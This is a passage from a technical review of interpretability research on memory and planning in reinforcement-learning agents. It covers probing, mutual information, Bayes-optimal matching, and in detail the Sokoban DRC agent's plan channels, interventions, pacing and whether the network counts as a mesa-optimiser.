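so it was 1 just before the event and shrank slightly with each step further back. The game ran at about 7.5 steps per second, which puts the label for a tower that will fall in one minute at about 0.61. Training used slices of 34 seconds, too short to contain most of these events. At the end of each slice the decoder's own prediction therefore stood in for the unseen future.

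The decoders often predicted attacks 30–90 seconds ahead. In a match against the world champions in April 2019, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the agents were about to destroy them. In another game, the decoders stopped predicting an attack on a tower when an enemy came to defend it.

Raiman and colleagues took this as evidence of planning, reasoning that the recurrent state was one of the few things that could keep the team's actions consistent over long stretches of play. But a team that picks its best target afresh at every step will also be consistent as long as the situation changes slowly. The paper reports no decoder trained on the raw observations, so we can't tell how much of the coming attack was already apparent from the players' positions. The decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, and these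 predictions kept improving until the end of training. They can't have been the team's own plans, so the predictions about the team's own attacks need not reflect plans either.

### Mutual information and beliefs

A probe's score depends on the kind of probe. Mutual information avoids this by measuring how much one variable reveals about another, whatever form the relationship takes. For two variables X and Y with separate, countable values it is, in bits,

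I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

where the sum covers every pair of values. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), every logarithm is zero and so is the total. In a T-maze with two equally likely cues, a memory that always matches the cue carries 1 bit about it. One that matches it 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits.

Researchers can't calculate this sum directly for a recurrent state made of many continuous numbers. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated it by training a further network to give a score T to pairs of recurrent states and beliefs. For any such network,

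I ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln(average of eᵀ over mismatched pairs)

where dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. Training pushes the right-hand side as high as it will go, which gives an estimated lower bound.

Five types of recurrent network learned to predict the discounted reward that would follow each action. In a T-maze with a corridor of length 50, the mutual information between their hidden states and the correct belief rose during training along with the agents' returns, with a correlation of 0.82. No network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum return, and the best had about 6.5 bits.

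One bit is enough to solve the T-maze, but the belief covers the agent's own position as well as the goal's. There are 51 positions and two places for the goal, so a perfect belief carries log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits, of which 5.67 are about the agent's position. An agent can act well without knowing its position, because it can see when it has reached the junction, but it needs to know how far away the junction is to predict discounted reward. Lambrechts and colleagues note that predicting values generally takes more information than acting well. The 5-bit threshold is therefore probably due to the training method rather than the maze.

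The result is still good evidence of memory. If the observations are the four in Bakker's original maze, the present observation carries only about 0.3 bits about the agent's situation, since nearly every step of the corridor looks the same. Almost all the other decoded information must have come from earlier steps.

In another experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues added to the maze quantities that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. The agent received noisy readings of them along with its normal observations. During training, the recurrent state came to share more information with beliefs about the original maze and less with beliefs about the added quantities. The same happened in a hiking task where the agent saw only a noisy reading of its altitude. This fits Nayebi's point that tasks only force an agent to distinguish what they test. But with four irrelevant quantities in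 the maze, the recurrent state still held more information about them than about everything that mattered, because there was much more to know about them.

These are correlations, and a common cause might explain why some networks both played badly and had poor memories. The changes continued long after the agents reached the best possible return, so two agents that play equally well can differ a good deal in what they remember.

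### Matching an agent to a Bayes-optimal learner

High mutual information shows that the recurrent state contains the belief, but the state may also contain much else. An agent that stored its complete history would get the maximum score, since the belief can be calculated from the history. A stricter test is whether an agent's internal states correspond only to beliefs.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) developed such a test for agents that must learn a new task in every episode with their weights fixed. A simple example is the two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Mikulik and colleagues note that a Bayes-optimal player, one who makes perfect use of the evidence, needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each machine.

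The test checks whether the trained agent and the Bayes-optimal player, treated as two machines, can each simulate the other. You train one network to translate the agent's states into the optimal player's states and another to do the reverse. You then measure how far each translated state is from the correct one, and how much the return changes if a machine acts on the translated state instead of its own.

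It matters whether you can translate both from the agent's states to counts and from counts to the agent's states. Suppose an agent has played one machine twice. Winning then losing gives the same counts as losing then winning, so the optimal player is in the same state after both. If the agent is in a different state after each, you can still translate its states into counts, but you can't translate the counts back, because the same counts would have to map to two states. This failure means the agent carries more of its history than it needs.

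Mikulik and colleagues concluded that trained and optimal agents can approximately simulate each other. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, interpret the same results less favorably. They say the agents behaved almost optimally but their states did not match the minimal ones. They repeated the test on six kinds of task. In one, the agent has to choose between two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger, and can first listen for clues at a small loss of reward.

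In most of these tasks, ordinary memory-based agents came close to the best possible return. You could decode the optimal beliefs from their recurrent states, but reconstructing the recurrent states from the beliefs left large errors. Training the network to predict upcoming observations and rewards brought a small layer between the recurrent network and the policy much closer to the optimal beliefs. Reconstructing these agents' recurrent states from the beliefs still left large errors. The agents carried a less compact record from step to step and computed something like a belief from it each time.

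The ordinary agents failed on some harder tasks. One task had eleven slot machines. The last machine paid little, but its payout revealed which of the others was best. The ordinary agents learned to try it first but didn't use that information consistently.

Kuo and colleagues also found that the recurrent states of untrained networks could be decoded into optimal beliefs with little error. The random network kept a jumbled trace of past events, and the decoder was powerful enough to compute the belief from it. So successful decoding doesn't by itself show that the agent has learned anything.

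Path-dependent preferences would need the kind of extra history that the trained agents' states contain. But where the agents' returns were close to optimal, this history can't have changed those returns much.

### Systems trained to predict

Several recent studies probe systems that learn by predicting what will happen next. Memory is less surprising in these systems than in agents trained on reward alone, because good predictions often depend on things that are no longer visible. DreamerV3, for example, learns a recurrent model of its environment along with its policy. Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, found that the agent stores memories sparsely, and that small parts of the network are enough to store and act on them.

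In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed DreamerV3 and two similar systems, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, for positions and velocities on simple physical tasks such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart. They tested the probes on whole episodes held out from training and compared each with a probe fitted to shuffled labels. The probes' errors were mostly 0–7% of the shuffled-label probes' errors for positions, and were 3–22% for velocities.

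Velocity is a good test of memory because a single image doesn't show it. TD-MPC2 and LeWM normally receive three frames at a time, and with these their velocity errors on the cart task were 10–11% of the shuffled baseline. With only one frame, the errors rose to about 130%, which means the velocity information was gone and the memory in this case is just a short buffer of frames.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also show that a probe can score perfectly even when the system has a serious fault. In one experiment, they gave a planner the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to its predictions of how that state would change. A probe recovered the state perfectly at every noise level, while the planner's reward fell. The probe tests what information is present at one moment, so it doesn't show whether the system can update that information correctly.

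### Information that an agent carries but does not use

None of the decoding results above can show that an agent *uses* what the probe finds. In Lambrechts and colleagues' mazes, probes could still decode quantities that the agents had no use for. The memory transplant in Wijmans and colleagues' study comes closer, but the second agent had trained on transplanted memories. Its ability to take shortcuts shows that the first agent's memory contained usable information, but not that the first agent had used it.

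Wijmans and colleagues also cut off their agents' memory altogether. Doing this shows that an agent depends on its past, but not which part of the past matters. The blind agents might have needed a map, or only a record of recent collisions and which way they had been following the wall.

Zhang tried a more specific intervention on IRIS, shifting its activations along the direction a probe linked to the ball's position. Larger shifts changed the simulator's predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. But Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place, and a large enough shift in almost any direction might disturb a network's output. In a convincing test, researchers would predict how changing one decoded fact inside the agent should alter its behavior, then make the change and check. Researchers have done this with agents that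 play the puzzle game Sokoban.

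## Changing a Sokoban agent's plan and watching what it does

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a warehouse. In the version researchers usually study, the warehouse has 8 × 8 squares, some of them walls, with four boxes and four targets. The player can push one box at a time but can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. The agent gets a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for pushing one off and 10 for completing the level. It also gets −0.1 or −0.01 for each step, depending on the study, and an episode lasts at most about 120 steps.

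The agent sees the whole board at every step, and the board and the agent's move determine the next board. If we ignore the time limit, the theorem about fully observed environments applies, so optimal play doesn't require memory. Nayebi's theorem gives no reason to expect memory either, because two histories that end in the same board have the same prospects.

Unlike an agent in the T-maze, a Sokoban agent has no missing facts to store. If memory still helps it, the agent must be using that memory for something else, most likely to hold a partly worked-out plan.

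### The network and its thinking time

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that most of this research studies. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is laid out as a grid. Each square of the board has its own small group of memory cells, which the network updates using that square and its neighbours. The standard DRC stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before each move. The recurrent state carries over from each run to the next, including across time steps. The designers gave the network no simulator of the game and no search procedure, so any planning had to come from ordinary training on reward.

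After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest set. Most of these levels don't require memory in practice. A smaller version that Guez and colleagues trained with its memory reset at every step solved about 95% of them.

Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, and the agents then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The board doesn't change during those steps, so a memoryless policy would play no better after them, even if it chose its moves partly at random. The improvement must therefore come from the agents' internal state.

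### Decoding a plan square by square

The experiment with idle steps doesn't show what the internal state contains. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in it. They trained their own DRC and asked two questions about every square of the board:

- Will the agent step onto this square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction next time?
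- Will the agent push a box off this square later and, if so, in which direction next time?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so Bush and colleagues could label the squares only after the episode ended. They then trained linear probes to predict each square's label from the 32 memory-cell values that one layer holds for that square.

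Bush and colleagues used the F1 score because "never" is the right answer for most squares, which makes raw accuracy misleading. For each of the five answers, the F1 score combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with what fraction of the true cases it finds. They averaged the five scores.

The probes did far better than similar probes on the raw observation. This shows that the network has computed something about its future moves, but it isn't evidence of memory. The baseline probes received only one square or a 3 × 3 patch, while the network had processed the whole board. A network could compute the same plan afresh at every step, and a Sokoban network without any memory does produce decodable plans.

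Better evidence comes from watching the plan change while the board stays the same. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 passes through its layers. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour better as the passes went on. The first three passes happen within a single time step, so a network with no memory between steps could also improve its plan during them. Any later improvement depends on what the recurrent state carried over from earlier steps.

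The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent began to benefit from thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans were easiest to decode were generally those that solved the most additional levels when given five idle steps to think.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

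To find out whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues rewrote them. A linear probe has one vector of weights for each answer, and it favours an answer more strongly when the activations point further in that vector's direction. So the researchers can write an answer onto a square by adding its vector w to the square's activations g:

g′ = g + w

The agent could solve each test level by either a short or a long route. In one set of levels, the agent had to walk to the part of the board that held all the boxes and targets. In the other, three boxes were already next to targets, and the agent could push the fourth by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The intervention wrote "never" onto squares along the short route and a direction onto the square where the long route began. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved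 the level by the long route.

As a control, Bush and colleagues repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the average success rate over five sets of vectors.

| Route and layer changed | Probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's route, layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's route, layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, layer 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
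| Box's route, layer 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's route, layer 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied a lot, with standard deviations of 33–38 percentage points for the agent's route. Perhaps almost any large disturbance along the short route can sometimes divert the agent from it. The result is clearest for the box's route in layer 3, where the probe vectors worked four times out of five and random vectors almost never did.

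The sample is also less varied than it looks, because the 200 levels of each type were 25 hand-made levels, each in eight rotated and reflected versions.

The experiment shows that the decoded plan affects what the agent does. It doesn't show that the agent keeps an altered plan, because the researchers rewrote the short route at every step. It also doesn't show any change in what the agent pursues, since the agent still solved the level and only took longer.

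### Changing one move at a time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained another DRC, for 2 billion steps, and used difficult levels from a standard collection instead of hand-made ones. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

Their intervention makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level α:

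h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) ÷ ‖p‖²

Here h is the vector of activations at a square, p is the probe's vector for that direction, and h·p is the probe's score. If the score is already above α, nothing changes. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other answers to zero. They then measured how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended. They had to tune α, because small values might have no effect and large ones could make the agent act at random.

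They did this for four probes. The "best case" column counts a success if any of three alternatives worked, such as the three other directions a box could go.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
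| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because many of the failures seemed to involve moves that would have ruined the level. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if it later had to get the box away from that wall. But three tries will succeed more often than one in any case. If each try had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one would work

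1 − 0.507³ ≈ 87%

of the time, which is more than the observed 82.5%. The same calculation gives about 20%, 16% and 13% for the other three probes, almost exactly what Taufeeque and colleagues found. So the best-case figures don't tell us whether the agent was avoiding ruinous moves, and the averages are the better guide to how much control the interventions gave.

### Why an accurate probe may have little effect

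The probe for the agent's own direction was fairly accurate, yet changing the representation it read altered the agent's behaviour only 7.1% of the time. One likely reason is that the agent's route follows from its plan for the boxes. If the plan is to push a box left, the agent has to get to the box's right-hand side. Changing the stored route doesn't remove that requirement, so the network can compute the route again. Taufeeque and colleagues found support for this in simple hand-made levels, where changing the represented direction had a strong effect only when the plan for the boxes didn't determine the route.

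Another reason is that the network stores parts of the plan on many squares. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations only at the square that the agent, box or target currently occupied. The activations for the rest of the board still fitted the old plan, and the network may have used them to restore it. Replacing a plan completely would require knowing where the network stores each part, which *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) investigates in the same kind of network.

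These two reasons also help explain why Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent's walk in over 90% of cases. In their levels, the plan for the boxes didn't depend on how the agent reached them. The researchers also repeatedly changed several squares along the route.

Interventions can also be less effective in a layer where probes are more accurate. Bush and colleagues studied a DRC with nine layers that ran only once per move. Probes for box directions were somewhat more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but interventions on the box's route worked much better in layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the plan, but the network can revise it in only one of them.

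Two of Taufeeque and colleagues' examples show what happens after an intervention stops. In one level, the agent could take either of two equally good paths. Without intervention, it went right for three steps, then turned back and went left. When the researchers wrote the right-hand path into its activations on the first step only, it kept going right. After three steps the board was the same in both runs, so the current board can't explain why the agent turned back in only one of them. This is only one level, but repeated interventions can't provide this kind of evidence for a stored plan.

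In the other example, the researchers imposed a roundabout route for a box in a nearly empty level. The agent followed it for the four steps on which they intervened, then switched to a shorter route. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent usually abandons an inferior plan once the interventions stop. An imposed plan can therefore change the agent's actions temporarily without giving it a lasting preference for the route.

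### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, which they call pacing. Pacing leaves the board unchanged, and the agent receives a penalty of 0.1 for every step. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps.

Their explanation is that pacing gives the network time to improve its plan before it makes a push it can't undo. This agent had only four actions, one for each direction, so it couldn't simply wait.

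The decoded plans fit this explanation. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matching time steps outside cycles. During cycles, the score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at other times, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a poor plan has more room to improve whether or not the agent is in a cycle.

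Interventions on the agent's behaviour are more convincing. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also stopped the agent just before it entered a cycle and made it wait for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, so the walking itself had evidently made little difference to what it did next.

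They also retrained the network with an extra action that let it wait in place. They varied the penalty for waiting from 0.05 to 0.1, while the penalty for each move stayed at 0.1. When the penalty for waiting was lower, the agents waited more and walked in circles less, but the total number of steps they spent on the two stayed about the same. Some cycles remained, and these may have been accidental.

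Pacing is evidence of internal state that you can see from the agent's behavior alone. A memoryless agent that always made the same move on the same board could never leave a cycle, because it would repeat the same moves each time it returned to the starting board. A memoryless agent that chose partly at random could leave by chance, but waiting six steps would not make it less likely to start a cycle, because its move probabilities would depend only on the board.

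The agent could do all of this without representing its behavior as pacing. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle had an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Training may simply have made circling more likely when the plan was poor.

### Whether pacing conflicts with maximising reward

Pacing can be worth the extra moves for an agent that needs several steps to find a good plan. It looks like a failure to maximise reward if you consider only the board, because an agent with unlimited computing power would find the best move immediately and never pace.

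Suppose an agent can solve a level in 30 steps. It earns 10 for finishing and 4 for the boxes, and pays 3 for the steps, for a total of 11. Six steps of pacing reduce this to 10.4. If instead the agent gets one box stuck and places the other three, it earns 3 and pays 12 over 120 steps, for a total of −9. An agent with a 90% chance of solving the level expects

0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (−9) = 9

without pacing. With pacing, it does better if its chance of success rises to about 93%.

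This calculation leaves out the discount factor, which was 0.97 in training. At that rate, a six-step delay reduces the value of every later reward by about 17%, so a long pause is worthwhile only if it greatly improves the chance of success. When Taufeeque and colleagues imposed six idle steps, the agent solved 6.9% of levels that it had failed without them, and failed 2.2% that it had solved. In half of all levels, it succeeded both times with the same return.

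The extra time helped most where the agent would otherwise have acted too soon. On levels that it solved only with the extra time, it had otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. An agent that paused only on levels like these could be using its time well. The early cycles roughly fit this pattern, since they tend to start when the plan is poor, but Taufeeque and colleagues didn't show that the agent paces for as long as would maximise its reward.

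Pacing rules out a model in which the agent's choice depends only on the board, but it is compatible with a fixed ranking of outcomes. You can describe the agent as preferring solved levels and few wasted steps throughout, while its plan for achieving them is still incomplete. An observer who ignored the plan might wrongly conclude that the agent liked pacing.

### How far the results extend

The DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban because its memory has a place for every square of the board, and a push affects only nearby squares. This probably makes plans easier to learn and certainly makes them easier to find. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in DRCs with other numbers of layers and passes, and Taufeeque and colleagues saw pacing in a small DRC with one layer and one pass per move, but these networks are all close relatives of the original. The two studies also share an author,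 Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

The evidence is weaker in the one other game that Bush and colleagues tried, Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They first looked for the agent's route over the rest of the episode, as in Sokoban, and found little sign of it. After trying other possibilities, they could decode which squares the agent would step off in the next 16 steps, though the scores were fairly low. The agent seemed to plan as far as some nearby goal, such as a pill that makes the ghosts edible, and often changed large parts of its plan. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary and report no interventions in this game, so it is unclear whether the decoded routes affect what the agent does.

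Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it formed internal plans. The team had no internet access and did not receive Bush and colleagues' paper. Over three runs, the team's reports recovered an average of 8.3 of that paper's 11 main findings. They included nearly all the findings from probes but only about 60% of those from interventions, and they missed the finding that plans grow both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

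This adds some support, because the team had to back each finding with its own experiments. But it isn't an independent replication, because Du and Chung supplied the trained agent, Chung is also an author of the original paper, and that paper may have been in the training data of some of the AI models. The project also used the same game, so it can't show whether agents in other environments store plans this way.

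## How the Sokoban network stores, revises and chooses plans

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a plan, and an intervention can show that the plan affects what the agent does. Explaining how the network builds the plan, and why it drops one route and keeps another, also requires reading the weights. The weights stay the same on every level, so a rule that researchers find in them also applies to levels they never tested. Researchers still need experiments to find out how much each rule matters.

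Most networks' weights are too complicated to read this way. The DRC's are easier to read because it applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square of the board. A kernel determines how activity at a square and its neighbours raises or lowers activity at that square on the next pass, so you can read it as a local rule, such as "if this square is active, activate the one to its right".

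Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the kernels of the same DRC whose pacing the 2024 study had described. Their paper, *Interpreting learned search*, was published as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

### Path channels

Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, which makes 96 per square. A channel is the map of one of these numbers across the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand. In 20 of them, strong activity at a square means that the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction. Another ten do the same for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark targets, eight pick out the next move and 21 have no clear function.

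The network stores a plan as a direction on each square rather than as a list of moves. Following the directions from square to square gives the route.

This creates a problem when two boxes have to leave the same square in different directions, for example when the agent must push one box right and later push another down. A long-term channel holds "down" while the short-term channel for "right" is active and suppresses the short-term channel for "down". Once the agent has pushed the first box, the suppression ends and "down" moves into its short-term channel.

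The short-term channels predicted box moves over the next ten steps with a score above 95%, where guessing would score 50%. With the long-term channels included, the predictions stayed that accurate up to 50 steps ahead.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the channels directly to see whether the agent would take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for box channels and 53.2% for agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. All four are best-case figures, and the difference for boxes is within the margin of error.

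Inspecting the weights also confirms that the network derives the agent's route from its plan for the boxes. One kernel copies activity from a "box down" channel to an "agent down" channel one square higher, where the agent has to stand to push the box. Other kernels then build a path from the agent to the box.

### How paths grow and how the network prunes them

The network starts a path from both the box and the target. The kernels applied to the board activate squares just beyond each box in the direction of a possible push, and squares just before each target. In a "box right" channel, for example, activity appears to the right of boxes and to the left of targets. Bush and colleagues had seen plans grow from both ends in their probe results, and the kernels show why.

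On later passes, extension kernels copy the activity one square further along. Some carry it forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. Turn kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's. They have smaller weights, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Walls and targets contribute negative activity, which stops the path from running through them.

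Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model, meaning a model of how the agent's actions change the board. The kernels encode a rule of the game, that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. But the network plans for each box separately and has no single representation of the whole board several pushes ahead. In one level from the earlier study, the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target.

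The extension kernels can also carry negative activity, which lets the network abandon a bad path. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this on a large 20 × 20 level. The path growing backward from the target reached junction A, where it could go straight up or turn. It went straight up because the straight kernels are stronger. It then hit a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall.

The second wall produced strong negative activity, which spread back along the path and weakened the route through A. The alternative route from A then grew and met the path coming from the box. The path had reached the second wall by the sixth time step, and the network had found the correct route by the tenth. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad path and continued it through the wall.

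The weights may also explain why the agent fails on some large levels. Activity fades as it spreads, so paths rarely extend beyond 10–15 squares. In zig-zag levels of 16 × 16 squares or more, the agent failed however much time it was given to compute. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend and maintain paths by 1.2, it solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 × 25. This is good evidence for their account because they used the mechanism to work out which weights to change. Larger increases could make the activity chaotic and leave the network stuck on wrong paths.

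### One box with two equally good routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are equally long. The network runs three passes per time step, so we can follow the choice pass by pass:

- By the second pass, parts of both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's square.
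- Over the next few passes, the extension kernels lengthen both routes.
- By the sixth pass, at the end of the second time step, "down" has won on the box's square.
- The kernels continue to extend the plan until about the eighth pass.

"Down" wins because the short-term channels compete. Each direction's channel reinforces itself and suppresses the others on the same square. By the end of training, the weights for this averaged about 0.5 for reinforcement and −0.2 for suppression. If we ignore everything else that feeds into the channels, activities d and r for "down" and "right" become

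d′ = 0.5d − 0.2r and r′ = 0.5r − 0.2d

Each pass multiplies the difference between them by 0.7 and their sum by 0.3, so the lead as a share of the total grows by a factor of about 2.3. If they start at 51 and 49, the weaker one falls below zero in five passes. In the real network, "down" gets its lead from slightly stronger self-reinforcement.

To check that the competition determines which route is chosen, Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active.

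The choice takes more than one time step, so the network has to carry the unfinished competition between plans from the first step to the second in its recurrent state. Leftover activity could therefore decide between closely matched plans. This may be why, in the earlier study, writing one of two equal paths into the network on the first step alone was enough to keep the agent on that path. The agent's history would then affect which route it takes but not how it ranks outcomes, since both routes lead to the same result in the same number of steps.

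### Erasing what the channels carried over

To measure how much the agent depends on stored plans, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the recurrent state in selected channels with the activations the network produced when run from a blank state on the previous observation. This removed whatever had built up in those channels over earlier steps, but kept anything the network could compute from that observation in one time step.

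The drops below are relative to the original network's solve rate, so they aren't percentage points. The last column applies them to the 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels that the original network solves.

| Channels replaced | Number | Relative drop in solve rate | Approximate solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | 32% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% | 45% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% | 69% |

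The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they involve the same number of channels. Losing the older contents of 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as losing those of the 37 other channels. Sokoban has no hidden facts to remember, so most of the lost information was probably the partly finished plan.

The path channels may store more than plans. In their informal notes on each channel, Taufeeque and colleagues say that one path channel appears to track time and another may do so, which would be useful in a game with a step limit. Replacing some channels but not others also creates a mismatch between old and new activity, which could itself impair the network. The experiment shows how much this trained network relies on its memory, which may be more than Sokoban requires.

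An LSTM passes on both the contents of its memory cells and an output computed from them. In a cruder ablation, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output with its average value at the start of every time step, and the agent solved no levels. This result is less informative because an average over many levels doesn't look like the state for any real level, and the network may simply have broken down. Doing the same to the memory cells reduced performance by only 21%. This network carries most of its information forward in the output, which is unusual for an LSTM.

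### Four more training runs

Everything above comes from one trained network, and another training run might have produced a different solution. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore trained four more DRCs from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels automatically, counting a channel as a path channel if its score for predicting moves in some direction was above 95%. This method is imperfect, as it recovered the original network's hand-made labels for box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%.

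The four new networks had between 28 and 36 planning channels each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had kernels that extend paths forward and backward, and all had both short-term and long-term channels, though one had only two long-term channels. The pattern of reinforcement and suppression appeared in most of the networks.

The original network developed this last pattern early. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked it with

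(self − cross) ÷ (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channel to itself and "cross" is the average weight between different directions. The measure went from about −1 to +1 within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps. It equals +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small they are, so it shows when the pattern appeared but not when it became strong. Both weights continued to grow afterwards.

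The replication makes it unlikely that the path channels were a fluke of one run. It covered the channels and kernels but not the carry-over ablation. All five networks had the same design and played the same game, so a network with a different design might solve Sokoban differently.

### Whether the network has a learned value function

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given situation. Planning programs often use one to compare plans without following each to the end. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of activity in the path channels serves as a value function, because it spreads along a path and determines whether the network keeps that path.

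These "values" differ from the reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so, ignoring discounting, a ten-step route yields 0.4 less reward than a six-step one to the same target. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels don't capture this difference. The network favors short routes because their two ends meet sooner. If each end grew by one square per pass, a six-square path would connect after three passes and a ten-square path after five, by which time the short path would already be suppressing the long one.

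Someone who saw only the agent's behaviour might reasonably model it with a utility function that has a small penalty per step. That function would predict the agent's choices well as long as the shortest route was also the first to connect, but it could fail when a longer route connected first. Turn kernels are weaker than straight ones, for example, so a long straight route might connect before a shorter one with several turns.

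Taufeeque and colleagues had reached a very different conclusion in a May 2025 revision of their earlier paper. They reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They had found no sign of several plans at once, and the network's thinking time on a level had little relation to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it.

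The researchers had also looked for plan values directly. Besides choosing moves, the network has a separate output, the critic, which estimates future reward and is used in training. Probes on the whole board recovered the critic's estimate almost perfectly (R² of 0.977–0.997), which is unsurprising because the critic computes it from the network's activations. The probes were probably counting how many squares the agent still had to cross, which almost determines the remaining reward. Probes on single squares reached only 0.41–0.79, and the researchers found no pattern in them that matched the values of different plans.

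In the level with two equal routes, the network holds two plans at once and chooses between them. But it chooses between directions on a single square, based on how strongly the kernels have built each path. A path that hits a wall loses activity, so the network does evaluate paths in a limited sense. Taufeeque and colleagues haven't found anything that predicts where each complete plan leads and compares the results. They also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change which plan the network chooses for no apparent reason.

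I think the evidence supports a mechanism for choosing between paths better than it supports a value function.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues have also softened their wording. In their slides for a 2026 conference, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they describe what they found as "sort of a value function".

### Whether the network is a mesa-optimiser

The same slides call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal search. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

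Whether the DRC searches depends on how search is defined. The researchers had already called it a mesa-optimiser in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about their early results. A commenter asked whether extra time might only let the network extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would. The kernels suggest that search and feature extraction partly overlap here. Each pass applies simple local rules, much as ordinary feature extraction does, but over many passes those rules extend some paths and eliminate others.

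*A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes a simpler network that marks dead ends, then marks any junction that leads only to dead ends, until only the route between two points remains. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is very limited. The label can therefore apply to a method that never has to score a complete route.

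The requirement of an explicit objective is harder for the DRC to meet. A utility function can describe an agent's choices without existing inside the agent. To represent one, the network would need an internal quantity that tracks how good an outcome is, regardless of the route to it, and that determines which plan the agent chooses.

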